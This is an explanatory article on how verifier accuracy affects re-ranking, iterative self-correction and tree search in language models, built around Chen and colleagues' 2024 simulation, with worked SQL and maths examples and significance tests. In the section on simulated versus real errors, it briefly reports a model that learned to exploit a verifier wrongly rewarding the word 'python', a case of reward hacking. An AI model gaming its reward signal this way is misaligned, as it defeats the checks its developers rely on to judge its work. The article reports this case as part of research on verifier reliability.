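# How accurate a verifier must be before iterative self-correction and tree search beat re-ranking in language models

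## How do re-ranking, iterative correction and tree search use a verifier?

A large language model that fails a multi-step problem on one attempt will often solve it on another. Developers take advantage of this by using more computation at inference. The model generates several candidate answers or revises one, a verifier scores the results, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. Whether this helps depends on whether the model produces a correct answer and the verifier picks it out.

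*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) divides a system that uses a verifier into three parts. The *generator* is the language model that proposes complete answers or single steps. The *verifier*, which the paper calls a discriminator, scores the proposals; it can be another language model, the same model under a different prompt, a test suite or a proof checker. The *planning method* determines when each of them runs and how the scores are used. The paper compares three planning methods: re-ranking, iterative correction and tree search. Iterative correction and tree search clearly beat re-ranking only when the verifier was right about 90 per cent of the time or more.

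One of their tasks is text-to-SQL, which means turning an ordinary question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. A sample question, about a database of singers, reads: "What are all distinct countries where singers above age 20 are from?" To get a score, they show a language model the question and a query, ask whether the query is correct, and take the probability that the model's next word is "Yes". Suppose the generator writes five queries and the verifier scores them like this:

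| Candidate query | Fault | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT DISTINCT country FROM singer WHERE age > 20` | none | 0.81 |
| `SELECT country FROM singer WHERE age > 20` | repeats countries | 0.74 |
| `SELECT DISTINCT country FROM singer WHERE age >= 20` | includes 20-year-olds | 0.62 |
| `SELECT DISTINCT country FROM singer` | ignores age | 0.35 |
| `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT country) FROM singer WHERE age > 20` | gives a number, not a list | 0.22 |

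### Re-ranking

1. Sample n complete queries independently.
2. Score each one with the verifier.
3. Return the query with the highest score.

Re-ranking, also called best-of-n, calls the verifier n times, here five, and only after the generator has finished. Many verifier errors are harmless, because an error matters only when it ranks a wrong query above every right one. If the verifier swapped the scores 0.35 and 0.22, the user would still get the right query. If it gave the query without `DISTINCT` 0.85 instead of 0.74, that query would win and the user would see some countries twice. No later step builds on the choice, so the error has no further effect.

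### Iterative correction

1. Sample n complete queries, score them and keep the best.
2. If its score is above a limit, return it.
3. Otherwise show it to the generator, ask for a fix, and sample n revisions.
4. Score the revisions. If the best of them outscores the kept query, it takes that query's place.
5. Go back to step 2, and give up after a set number of rounds or when the score has stopped rising.

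Chen and colleagues set n to five and the limit to 0.99, and allowed up to ten rounds of correction, stopping early after three rounds without improvement. In the example, the right query scores 0.81, which is below the limit, so the loop prompts the generator to fix a correct query. The correction prompt they print for this same question presents the right query to the generator as "buggy".

The verifier now has to score the right query above every new revision. Three rounds without improvement add fifteen revisions, so the verifier produces twenty scores where re-ranking needed five, and a full run of ten rounds would take 55. If a single wrong revision scores above 0.81, it replaces the right query. Verifier errors can also end the loop too soon, either because a wrong query scores above 0.99 or because real improvements don't score higher. A better verifier gives higher scores to more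 of those improvements, which keeps the loop running and makes the method slower. On Spider, a text-to-SQL benchmark, the loop averaged 1.275 rounds with a simulated verifier set to 60 per cent accuracy and 1.725 rounds with a perfect one.

### Tree search

Tree search scores queries before they are finished. In the version Chen and colleagues tested, each step is one SQL clause, such as `SELECT DISTINCT country`.

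1. From a stored list of partial queries, select the one with the highest score.
2. Ask the generator for several possible next clauses.
3. Let the generator finish each extended query. The results are *sampled completions*, also known as simulations or rollouts.
4. Score the completions. Each new clause takes the highest score among the completions that start from it.
5. Pass the best score back to the partial query, store the extended versions, and repeat. Stop when the list contains a complete query.

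Suppose the search starts with three possible openings, `SELECT DISTINCT country`, `SELECT country` and `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT country)`, and completes each one twice. Each opening takes the score of its best completion. If those scores are the ones in the table, the openings get 0.81, 0.74 and 0.22, and the search continues from `SELECT DISTINCT country`. Choosing this one clause requires scoring six completions. Without backtracking, a three-clause query requires up to 18 scores, or up to 75 with five options and five completions of each at every step.

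In tree search, a wrong verdict affects every answer that shares the same opening. If one completion of `SELECT country` scores 0.95 by mistake, the search moves into that branch, where every query it can build lacks `DISTINCT`. The correct opening stays in the list at 0.81, but the search may never return to it. Chen and colleagues observed that after a wrong partial program received a high score, the search hardly explored anything else. Even a perfect verifier can undervalue a good opening if the generator happens to finish it badly each time.

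Chen and colleagues tried scoring partial programs directly, but found that language models struggled to judge them. Tree search therefore scores completions of each partial program, which is the main reason it is slow. On Bird, a harder text-to-SQL benchmark, with CodeLlama-13B as both generator and verifier, re-ranking took 17.3 seconds per question, iterative correction took 76.1 and tree search took 296.0.

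Other designs commit less quickly. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, a method known as LATS, choose the branch s with the highest value of

V(s) + w·√(ln N(p) / N(s)),

where V(s) is the average result from that branch so far, N(s) counts the visits to it, N(p) counts the visits to its parent, and w sets the weight of the second term. That term grows for branches the search has neglected, so a branch with one bad score can get another turn. Chen and colleagues' version has no such term and always takes the top score. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) lists further variants, including some in which a process reward model, trained to score single steps, replaces the completions. Its advice is to use tree search where a reliable check on the finished answer exists.

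### Measuring the generator and the verifier

*Coverage*, or pass@n, is the share of problems for which at least one of n candidates is right. It depends on the generator, not the verifier. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, coverage on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, that is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so averaging p over a whole benchmark before applying it greatly overestimates coverage. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27 per cent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, coverage after ten attempts would be 96 per cent. Actual coverage is 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

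Coverage limits the accuracy of re-ranking, since no verifier can select an answer that is not among the candidates. Real verifiers can fall far short of this limit. On MATH, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, raised coverage from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent by increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000. When they selected answers by majority vote or with reward models, which are trained to score answers, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, call the difference between coverage and the success achieved the generation-verification gap.

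An *oracle* is a verifier that checks answers against the known correct ones, which experimenters have but users do not. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), on 512 school maths questions with 32 samples each, re-ranking with an oracle scored 0.772, equal to the coverage. When the experimenters flipped a random 10 per cent of the verdicts, the score fell to 0.531. With half of them flipped, it fell to 0.211, no better than taking a single sample.

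For a verifier that accepts or rejects answers, the *true-positive rate* is the share of right answers it accepts, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If it accepts 9 of 10 right answers and 4 of 40 wrong ones, its true-positive rate is 0.9 and its false-positive rate is 0.1.

At those rates, 4 of the 13 accepted answers are wrong, and more sampling does not change that proportion. Iyengar derives the chance of success when the system picks at random among the accepted answers. If t and f are the true-positive and false-positive rates, a sample is both right and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted at all with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). The chance of success after n samples is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ). With p = 0.2 and the rates above, that gives 0.54 for five samples and 0.69 for twenty. This chance cannot exceed 9/13, or 0.692, although coverage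 at twenty samples is already 0.99.

Chen and colleagues instead measure *discrimination accuracy*. Among pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, this is the share in which the right answer scores higher. Random guessing scores 50 per cent. The singer example has four such pairs, so if only the query without `DISTINCT` outscores the right one, discrimination accuracy on that question is 75 per cent, but re-ranking still returns the wrong query. Accept-or-reject rates can be converted to this measure. If a verifier accepts right answers at a rate of 0.9 and wrong ones at 0.1, with independent errors, it accepts the right answer and rejects the wrong one in 81 per cent of pairs and treats both alike in 18 per cent. Splitting the ties evenly gives a discrimination accuracy of 90 per cent. A verifier can therefore be 90 per cent accurate on pairs while nearly a third of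 the answers it accepts are wrong.

### A verdict and an explanation

All these measures concern verdicts, which can be right, wrong, or a number in between. An explanation states what is wrong, as a compiler's error message does. Re-ranking can't use explanations because it never revises anything. Iterative correction can, but Chen and colleagues' correction prompt tells the model only that the query is faulty, so their experiments test correction guided by verdicts.

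*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) separates the two kinds of feedback. One model acts, an evaluator returns a score, and a third model turns a bad score into a written account of what probably went wrong, which the acting model reads before its next attempt. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) asks for comments that name a specific passage and propose a concrete change. With generic comments instead, the share of programs made faster fell only from 27.5 to 26.0 per cent, but the score for reversing the sentiment of a text fell from 43.2 to 31.2. That score reflects how often judges preferred the output in a side-by-side comparison.

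Explanations can also be wrong in ways that a verdict cannot. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases in which revision did not help. In 33 per cent of them, the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61 per cent it suggested an unsuitable fix. The model incorrectly applied a good suggestion in only 6 per cent.

The evidence is mixed on how much an explanation adds to a correct verdict. In the planning experiments of *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), a model's first plan was valid in 40 per cent of cases. Repeated attempts with an accurate verdict raised this to 74 per cent. Naming the first error as well raised it to 86 per cent, or six more valid plans out of fifty, and listing every error gave the same result. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (2024) reports that, with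 an exact checker, sampling again from an unchanged prompt helped about as much as any feedback did.

More recent models can improve substantially with only a pass/fail verdict, at least in programming. In *Seq@K* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher on two coding benchmarks when it was told after each failed attempt that it had failed than when it made five independent attempts. On tasks marked against a rubric, the same feedback added one point on average across six models. On those tasks, critiques written without access to the rubric fixed about as many faults as independent retries, while critiques written with access fixed many more. Most likely, a critique helps when it contains something the generator could not have worked out alone.

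### Where the methods came from

Iterative correction and tree search took their current form in 2023, both with results that simple sampling seemed unable to match. In Self-Refine, one model drafts an answer, comments on it and revises it. Human judges preferred its final output to all four plain samples they compared it with, but the method gained almost nothing in maths. Reflexion reached 91 per cent on the programming benchmark HumanEval, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4 alone. Its verifier was a set of tests that the model wrote itself. On another benchmark, MBPP, Reflexion did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone, which Shinn and colleagues attribute to bad tests. Of the programs that passed the tests, 16.3 per cent were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4 per cent on HumanEval. They call this figure a false-positive rate, although its denominator is the number of accepted programs rather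 than the number of wrong ones.

The argument for tree search was that an early mistake can ruin the rest of an attempt. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. About 60 per cent of ordinary step-by-step attempts had already failed after the first step. Their search kept the five most promising partial solutions at every step, with GPT-4 itself judging whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24. It solved 74 per cent of the games, while a hundred ordinary samples solved 49 per cent, even with an oracle to pick the best. Yao and colleagues wrote that the model's valuations "do not need to be perfect", which was reasonable for this puzzle because a few quick sums often show whether a partial solution can still work.

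LATS, which added written reflections to the search, correctly answered 63 per cent of a set of HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The best of 50 independent attempts by a comparable agent got 38 per cent. But on HotpotQA both LATS and Reflexion checked each answer against the dataset's answer key, so they made their gains there with an oracle as the verifier.

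## Where does the 90 per cent figure come from?

The figure comes from a simulation that Chen and colleagues presented at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024. A real verifier has a fixed accuracy, so testing 60, 80 or 100 per cent requires an artificial one. The researchers made theirs by starting with an oracle and adding errors at a rate they could set. They then ran re-ranking, iterative correction and tree search at different error rates, always with the same generator.

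### The generator and the problems

The generator was CodeLlama-13B, an open model for writing code that Meta released in 2023. It sampled five candidates at a time. The problems came from three benchmarks: Spider and Bird for text-to-SQL, and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. For GSM8K, the model wrote short Python programs to compute the answers.

Chen and colleagues used 400 questions from Spider, 300 from Bird and 500 from GSM8K. For the two SQL benchmarks they took 100 questions from each difficulty level, which made the samples harder than the originals. The hardest level makes up 9.4 per cent of Bird's development set but a third of their sample.

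For comparison, they also measured the generator without a verifier, using greedy generation, in which it writes a single answer by always choosing the most likely next word. It solved 62.3 per cent of the questions in Spider, 16.0 per cent in Bird and 39.4 per cent in GSM8K.

### A verifier with adjustable accuracy

The artificial verifier handles each candidate in three steps.

1. Compare the candidate with the known right answer and compute a true score s between 0 and 1.
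2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is below a chosen value τ (tau), return s. Otherwise return 1 − s.

At τ = 1.0 the verifier is an oracle. At τ = 0.5 it returns the true score and its opposite equally often, so its scores don't help identify the right answers.

In maths, s is 1 if the program's answer matches the known answer and 0 if it differs or the program crashes. In SQL, s can fall between 0 and 1. The verifier runs the candidate and the *gold query*, the dataset's reference answer, and compares the first five rows of their results. Reading only five rows saves time, since a query can run for more than ten minutes on some of Bird's databases.

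Chen and colleagues give an example in which both queries return a country's number and name:

| Row | Gold result | Candidate's result | Matching cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, usa | 1, usa | 2 |
| 2 | 2, germany | 4, japan | 0 |
| 3 | 4, japan | 6, japan | 1 |
| 4 | 5, italy | (none) | 0 |

Three cells match. That is 3/8 of the gold result, or 0.375, and 3/6 of the candidate's result, or 0.5. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

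s = (2 × 0.375 × 0.5) / (0.375 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43.

When the verifier errs on this candidate, it returns 0.57 instead. The candidate's second row occurs in the gold result but earns no credit because it is in the wrong position. This rule helps catch queries that sort their results wrongly, but it can also lower the score of a correct query that returns the same rows in a different order.

The paper states only that the verifier's accuracy is "at most τ". In maths the two are equal, provided that ties are split evenly. A right answer scores 1 with probability τ and 0 otherwise, and a wrong answer scores 0 with probability τ and 1 otherwise. In a pair of one right and one wrong answer:

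- The right answer scores higher with probability τ × τ = τ².
- The two scores are equal with probability 2τ(1 − τ), and the right answer wins half of these ties.

Discrimination accuracy is therefore τ² + τ(1 − τ) = τ. If ties counted as failures, a verifier at τ = 0.9 would be only 81 per cent accurate.

In SQL, a wrong query with partial credit can't tie with a right one that scores 1. If the verifier reports the right query's score correctly, that query gets 1 and ranks above the wrong one, whether the wrong one gets 0.43 or 0.57. If the verifier inverts the right query's score, that query gets 0 and ranks below the wrong one. The accuracy on such pairs is again τ. Accuracy falls below τ when a wrong query returns the same first five rows as the gold query, because the right and wrong queries then both have a true score of 1 and even the oracle cannot separate them.

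### What the three methods scored

Re-ranking accuracy rose linearly as Chen and colleagues increased τ. On the SQL benchmarks, all three methods needed a τ of around 0.8 to beat greedy generation, in which the model writes one query without a verifier.

Tree search did worse than both other methods at every setting up to τ = 0.8. At 0.9 its accuracy rose sharply and it began to overtake them. Iterative correction was usually indistinguishable from re-ranking until τ reached 1.0. With a perfect verifier, the percentages of problems solved were:

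| Benchmark | Greedy generation | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 62.3 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| Bird | 16.0 | 27.0 | 32.7 | 29.3 |
| GSM8K | 39.4 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 73.0 (100 problems) |

On GSM8K, tree search ran on only 100 of the 500 problems because it was so slow. Across the simulations it took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods.

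With a perfect verifier, re-ranking solves a maths problem whenever one of its five candidates is right. Its 64.1 per cent is therefore the generator's coverage with five samples, and another method can do better only by finding right answers that those samples miss. Iterative correction and tree search have more chances to do so, because correction can add up to fifty revisions and tree search completes many programs at every step. On Spider, re-ranking's five candidates included only about three different queries on average. Some of the other methods' lead at τ = 1.0 may therefore come from making more attempts rather than from revision or search themselves. Running re-ranking with as many candidates as the other methods would have shown how much.

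Tree search did worse than correction on Bird even though the verifier made no deliberate errors. Chen and colleagues examined the 25 questions that correction solved and tree search did not. In 12 of them, tree search had to choose between partial queries with equal scores and chose the wrong one. Such ties often occur early in a search, because the verifier may give every option a score of 0 if none of the completions so far is right.

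### Why a more accurate verifier makes correction run longer

In the simulation, iterative correction took more time per problem as τ rose. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that right answers require more rounds. Because of the stopping rule, a less accurate verifier cuts those rounds short.

The loop ends as soon as a candidate scores above 0.99. Suppose that the first five candidates are all wrong and that each has a true score of 0. The verifier inverts each score to 1 with probability 1 − τ, and a single inversion ends the loop. The chance that this happens in the first batch is 1 − τ⁵:

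| τ | Chance of stopping at once on a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 41% |
| 1.0 | 0% |

When the loop stops at the first batch, it returns the same answer as re-ranking would. At low τ, iterative correction is therefore mostly re-ranking, which helps to explain why the two methods' results were so hard to tell apart. At τ = 0.9, the loop still stops before any revision in four of every ten cases like this one, and each further batch of wrong answers carries the same risk. The chance of getting through the first batch and three rounds of wrong revisions without a false stop is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent, and only a perfect verifier ensures that every failed problem gets its full set of revisions.

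This calculation fits maths better than SQL, because a wrong SQL query can trigger a false stop only if its true score is 0, which happens when it crashes or returns nothing relevant. Inverting 0 gives 1, but inverting a partial-credit score such as 0.43 gives only 0.57.

### Which differences are statistically significant?

With a few hundred questions, a gap of several points can arise by chance. Chen and colleagues checked for this with McNemar's test, a standard way of comparing two methods on the same questions. It counts only the questions that one method solves and the other does not.

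Their worked example compares iterative correction with tree search on the 300 Bird questions:

| | Correction right | Correction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Tree search right** | 73 | 15 |
| **Tree search wrong** | 25 | 187 |

The methods' results differ on 40 questions, and correction does better on 25 of them. If the two methods were equally good, each of the 40 would be like a fair coin toss. Forty tosses split 25 to 15 or more unevenly 15 per cent of the time, so the p-value is 0.15. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which would have required a split of at least 27 to 13.

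The paper describes the test as measuring how likely the weaker method is to outperform the stronger one. Strictly, the p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two methods were equally good. The paper's second example shows that the number of disagreements matters as well as the totals. If correction had won ten questions and tree search none, the net lead would still be ten questions, but the p-value would be about 0.002.

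This table's caption names a fine-tuned CodeLlama model as the verifier, which appears to be a mistake. The table gives totals of 98 right answers for correction (32.7 per cent) and 88 for tree search (29.3 per cent), which are the scores from the oracle run. With the fine-tuned model, correction scored 26.3 per cent and tree search 21.7 per cent.

With a perfect verifier (τ = 1.0), tree search and iterative correction both show significant gains over re-ranking on Spider. Only iterative correction does on Bird, and neither method does on GSM8K. Even in this case, the evidence that they are better than re-ranking is limited to the SQL datasets, Spider and Bird.

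A non-significant result can also mean that the test was too small. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found this problem to be common in language-processing research. They use the customary minimum power of 80 per cent, meaning that a test should have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that exists. In one of their examples, 65 per cent of all people prefer one of two systems. A sample of 100 people would show a significant preference more than 80 per cent of the time, but a sample of 25 would do so only about 30 per cent of the time.

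In the Bird table, the methods disagree on 40 of 300 questions. At that rate of disagreement, one method would have to be about six points better than the other for the test to have 80 per cent power. Tree search led re-ranking by 2.3 points on Bird, so the test had little chance of confirming the gain. Tree search was run on only 100 GSM8K problems, so the gap there would have to be about ten points. The nine-point gap in the results table is misleading, because the 64.1 for re-ranking covers all 500 problems. For the significance test, Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 100.

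Card and colleagues add that when small experiments do find a significant difference, they tend to overestimate it, so the true gains on Spider and Bird may be smaller than the five to six points in the table.

### How precise is 90 per cent?

The tests and exact scores above all apply to τ = 1.0. The evidence for 0.9 is plotted curves and the remark that tree search starts to win there. Chen and colleagues are more definite in their abstract, where they write that the advanced methods need "at least 90% accuracy to achieve significant improvements over re-ranking". Their significance tests do not establish this for a verifier that is right 90 per cent of the time.

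The exact turning point is also uncertain, because tree search trailed re-ranking at 0.8 and led at 0.9, so the curves cross somewhere in between. On a poster about the same work, Chen and colleagues wrote that the verifier needs "up to 90% accuracy" for tree search to start beating re-ranking. If this means that 90 per cent is enough and slightly less might be, it fits the curves better than "at least".

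The 90 per cent figure also covers two methods with different thresholds. Tree search begins to beat re-ranking when the verifier is about 90 per cent accurate, while iterative correction usually needs a perfect verifier.

### How the simulated errors differ from real ones

Chen and colleagues then tested language models as verifiers, and the results broadly agreed with the simulation. But a real verifier with 90 per cent discrimination accuracy could behave quite differently from the artificial one at τ = 0.9, because its errors would follow a different pattern.

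The artificial verifier makes random errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. They find that this distinction often matters more than the error rate when developers use a verifier's scores to train a model. In one study they cite, a model trained with reversed rewards on 40 per cent of the questions still reached 72.0 per cent on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9 per cent without errors. In another, the success rate fell from 85.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent because the model learned to exploit a verifier that wrongly rewarded the word "python".

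Search and correction do not train the generator, so they can't cause that kind of collapse, but they do favour whatever the verifier scores highly. If a verifier always fails to detect a missing `DISTINCT`, each new batch of queries is another chance to pick one with that fault, and scoring more queries of the same kind will not expose the error.

Real errors also tend to cluster. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied rule-based checkers on nearly 25,000 groups of eight answers, each group written by a small model for one maths problem. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. Xin estimates that eight answers with errors this correlated are worth only about 1.7 independent ones. Part of the correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between problems, but the errors are still concentrated on certain problems.

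Such clustering could move the turning point in either direction. In the earlier example of five wrong answers with a true score of 0 and τ = 0.9, at least one answer gets a score of 1 in 41 per cent of cases if the errors are independent. If the verifier instead errs on all five or on none, this happens in only 10 per cent of cases. A verifier with clustered errors would therefore mislead search on fewer problems, but on those problems it would misjudge every answer, and further sampling could not help.

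The simulation also treats perfect agreement with the dataset (τ = 1.0) as perfect judgement. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports widespread mistakes in 500 questions from Bird's development set, which Chen and colleagues also sampled. Chen and colleagues had already excluded the training examples for one Bird database because of such errors. Wrong gold queries probably have little effect on the turning point, since the same queries also determine which final answers count as right, but they make the absolute scores on Bird harder to interpret.

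A further limit is that τ gives right and wrong answers the same error rate, so the simulation cannot show which kind of error does more damage. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) analyses an exhaustive search that backtracks whenever the verifier calls a branch dead. If the verifier wrongly rejects a good branch with probability α, and the path to a solution has to pass m checks, the search keeps that path with probability (1 − α)ᵐ, which is 35 per cent when α = 0.1 and there are ten checks. Failing to reject a dead branch only lengthens the search, because the search will eventually leave it. Chen and colleagues' tree search keeps low-scored branches in its list, so it may still return to a good branch that the verifier wrongly rejected.

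Real verifiers often make one kind of error more than the other. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on maths problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the verifier on the same benchmark rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. With ties split evenly, these rates correspond to discrimination accuracies of about 95 per cent for the checker and 75 per cent for the model. The artificial verifier at τ = 0.95 would match the rule-based checker on that measure, but it would accept one wrong answer in twenty, and each such acceptance would end the correction loop.

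## What happened when real language models served as the verifier?

Chen and colleagues then replaced the artificial verifier with real language models, keeping CodeLlama-13B as the generator. They measured how often each model scored a correct program above an incorrect one, and used the models' scores to run re-ranking, iterative correction and tree search.

### How a language model becomes a verifier

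As in the singer example, a candidate program's score is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the program is correct. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had asked models for the probability that their own answers were true, with encouraging results on a wide range of tasks.

Chen and colleagues tested six verifiers: CodeLlama-7B and CodeLlama-13B, a fine-tuned version of each, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. The prompts for the models without fine-tuning included one or two solved examples, each with a correct program marked "Yes" and an incorrect one marked "No". They fine-tuned both CodeLlama models on the benchmarks' reference queries, labelled "Yes", and on incorrect model-written queries, labelled "No". GSM8K's training set contains no Python programs, so there is no fine-tuned verifier for maths.

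OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely next words. If "Yes" was not among them but "No" was, the score was one minus the probability of "No". If both were missing, the score was 0.

### How accurate were the models?

Chen and colleagues paired every correct program from the re-ranking simulation with every incorrect one for the same question. This gave 409 pairs on Spider, 269 on Bird and 1,238 on GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the correct program scored higher.

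| Verifier | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 54.0 | 44.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2 | 49.4 | 62.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B, fine-tuned | 62.4 | 52.4 | – |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 69.7 | 62.1 | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0 | 64.3 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5 | 76.2 | 93.8 |

CodeLlama-13B did no better than chance on Bird. The smaller model scored 44.6%, which is not clearly worse than guessing, because with 269 pairs chance can shift the score by about six points either way. Fine-tuning brought CodeLlama-13B roughly level with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

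The CodeLlama models were even less useful for accepting or rejecting single queries. Chen and colleagues scored this task with macro F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for the right queries and another for the wrong ones, then averages the two scores. On Bird, all four CodeLlama verifiers got 46.7. A verifier that called every query wrong would get this score if 88 per cent of the queries were wrong, so all four models probably rejected every query.

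GPT-4-Turbo was the only verifier to exceed 90 per cent accuracy without help, and only in maths. Chen and colleagues left it out of the full runs because of its cost, so they never tested the most accurate real verifier with correction or tree search, the methods that were supposed to need an accurate one. They did report that it gave the top score to a correct program on 59.8 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 64.1 per cent for an oracle. For the other verifiers, this measure was within about two points of the re-ranking result, so re-ranking with GPT-4-Turbo would probably have solved about 60 per cent of the problems.

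### What does running the program add?

To find out why CodeLlama-13B did so badly on Bird, Chen and colleagues sampled 50 of the pairs it got wrong. In 25 of them, it had given the higher score to a query that would not run. A database can detect such errors immediately, such as a reference to a column that doesn't exist, without using a language model.

They therefore added two kinds of information. The first was an execution check, which runs the program and sets its score to 0 if it fails. The second was the execution result, which they included in the prompt as the first five rows that a query returned or the answer that a Python program computed.

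| Verifier and benchmark | Model alone | With check | With check and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, Spider | 58.2 | 78.7 | 83.6 |
| CodeLlama-13B, Bird | 49.4 | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| CodeLlama-13B, GSM8K | 62.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Spider | 67.0 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Bird | 64.3 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, GSM8K | 72.1 | 73.2 | 76.5 |
| CodeLlama-13B fine-tuned, Spider | 69.7 | 83.6 | 88.5 |
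| CodeLlama-13B fine-tuned, Bird | 62.1 | 82.2 | 85.1 |

The largest improvement was 30.2 points, for CodeLlama-13B on Bird, and checking whether the program runs accounts for 29.4 of those points alone. In maths, this check added only one or two points, presumably because a short arithmetic program usually runs even when its reasoning is wrong.

A program's output can expose errors that checking whether it runs would miss. One of the study's maths problems asks for the price of a pair of boots that costs five dollars more than two pairs of heels together. The heels cost 33 and 66 dollars, so the boots cost 104. A faulty program in the prompt assumes a price of 50 dollars, subtracts the cost of the heels and outputs −49. It runs without an error, but a price can't be negative. All five queries in the earlier singer example also run, so the check would leave their scores unchanged. Their results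 could still show that one query returns a number instead of a list, or that another repeats a country.

The check also makes the accuracy figures overstate how well the verifiers judge the harder pairs, in which both queries run. Since it raised CodeLlama-13B's accuracy on Bird by 29.4 points, the wrong query must have failed to run in at least 29.4 per cent of the pairs. Any verifier with the check gets those pairs right automatically. GPT-3.5-Turbo's overall accuracy of 89.2 per cent therefore corresponds to at most 85 per cent on pairs in which both queries run. If CodeLlama-13B had been guessing about the queries that failed, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the harder pairs would be about 74 per cent. On Spider, the same reasoning reduces 90.0 per cent to at most 87 per cent. The artificial verifier at τ = 0.9, by contrast, was equally reliable on subtle and obvious errors.

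Checking that a query runs and returns rows probably helps less with newer generators. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, had GPT-4o-mini write eight queries for each of 800 Bird questions and examined the most frequent query for each question. Right queries were no more likely than wrong ones to pass the check. Taking the most frequent query may already remove many that fail, which would make the check look weaker. But Tritto, Farano and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models*, also found only a small benefit when choosing among 32 queries from a newer generator, OmniSQL-7B. A single query was right on 63.9 per cent of Bird's development questions. Choosing a query that passed the check raised accuracy to 66.0 per cent, and choosing with a verifier trained to answer "Yes" or "No" raised it to 68.9 per cent.

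Running a program can be more useful when it tests what the program does. *R2E-Gym* (2025) trained one model to write tests for proposed software fixes and another to judge the fixes without running them. Together, the two selected better fixes than either did alone.

### Did better verifiers help correction and tree search?

Chen and colleagues ran all three planning methods with three of the verifiers. Each cell below gives the percentage of problems solved with the model's score alone, then the percentage solved with the execution check and result added.

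| Benchmark | Verifier | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | CodeLlama-13B | 57.5 → 65.5 | 51.7 → 62.0 | 55.5 → 62.5 |
| Spider | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.3 → 67.0 | 52.7 → 67.5 | 56.2 → 66.0 |
| Spider | CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 61.5 → 70.3 | 51.7 → 68.0 | 56.0 → 67.5 |
| Bird | CodeLlama-13B | 13.3 → 21.0 | 13.3 → 24.3 | 13.3 → 22.7 |
| Bird | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18.0 → 22.3 | 17.3 → 25.0 | 14.0 → 22.7 |
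| Bird | CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 14.3 → 23.7 | 13.0 → 26.3 | 13.0 → 21.7 |
| GSM8K | CodeLlama-13B | 39.7 → 42.8 | 10.2 → 42.2 | 41.0 → 46.0 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.0 → 47.6 | 37.0 → 48.4 | 50.0 → 51.0 |

Without execution, using a verifier usually lowered accuracy. On Spider, every combination of method and verifier scored below greedy generation, which solved 62.3 per cent of problems. On both SQL benchmarks, correction and tree search at best matched re-ranking. With the fine-tuned verifier on Spider, correction scored almost ten points lower than re-ranking.

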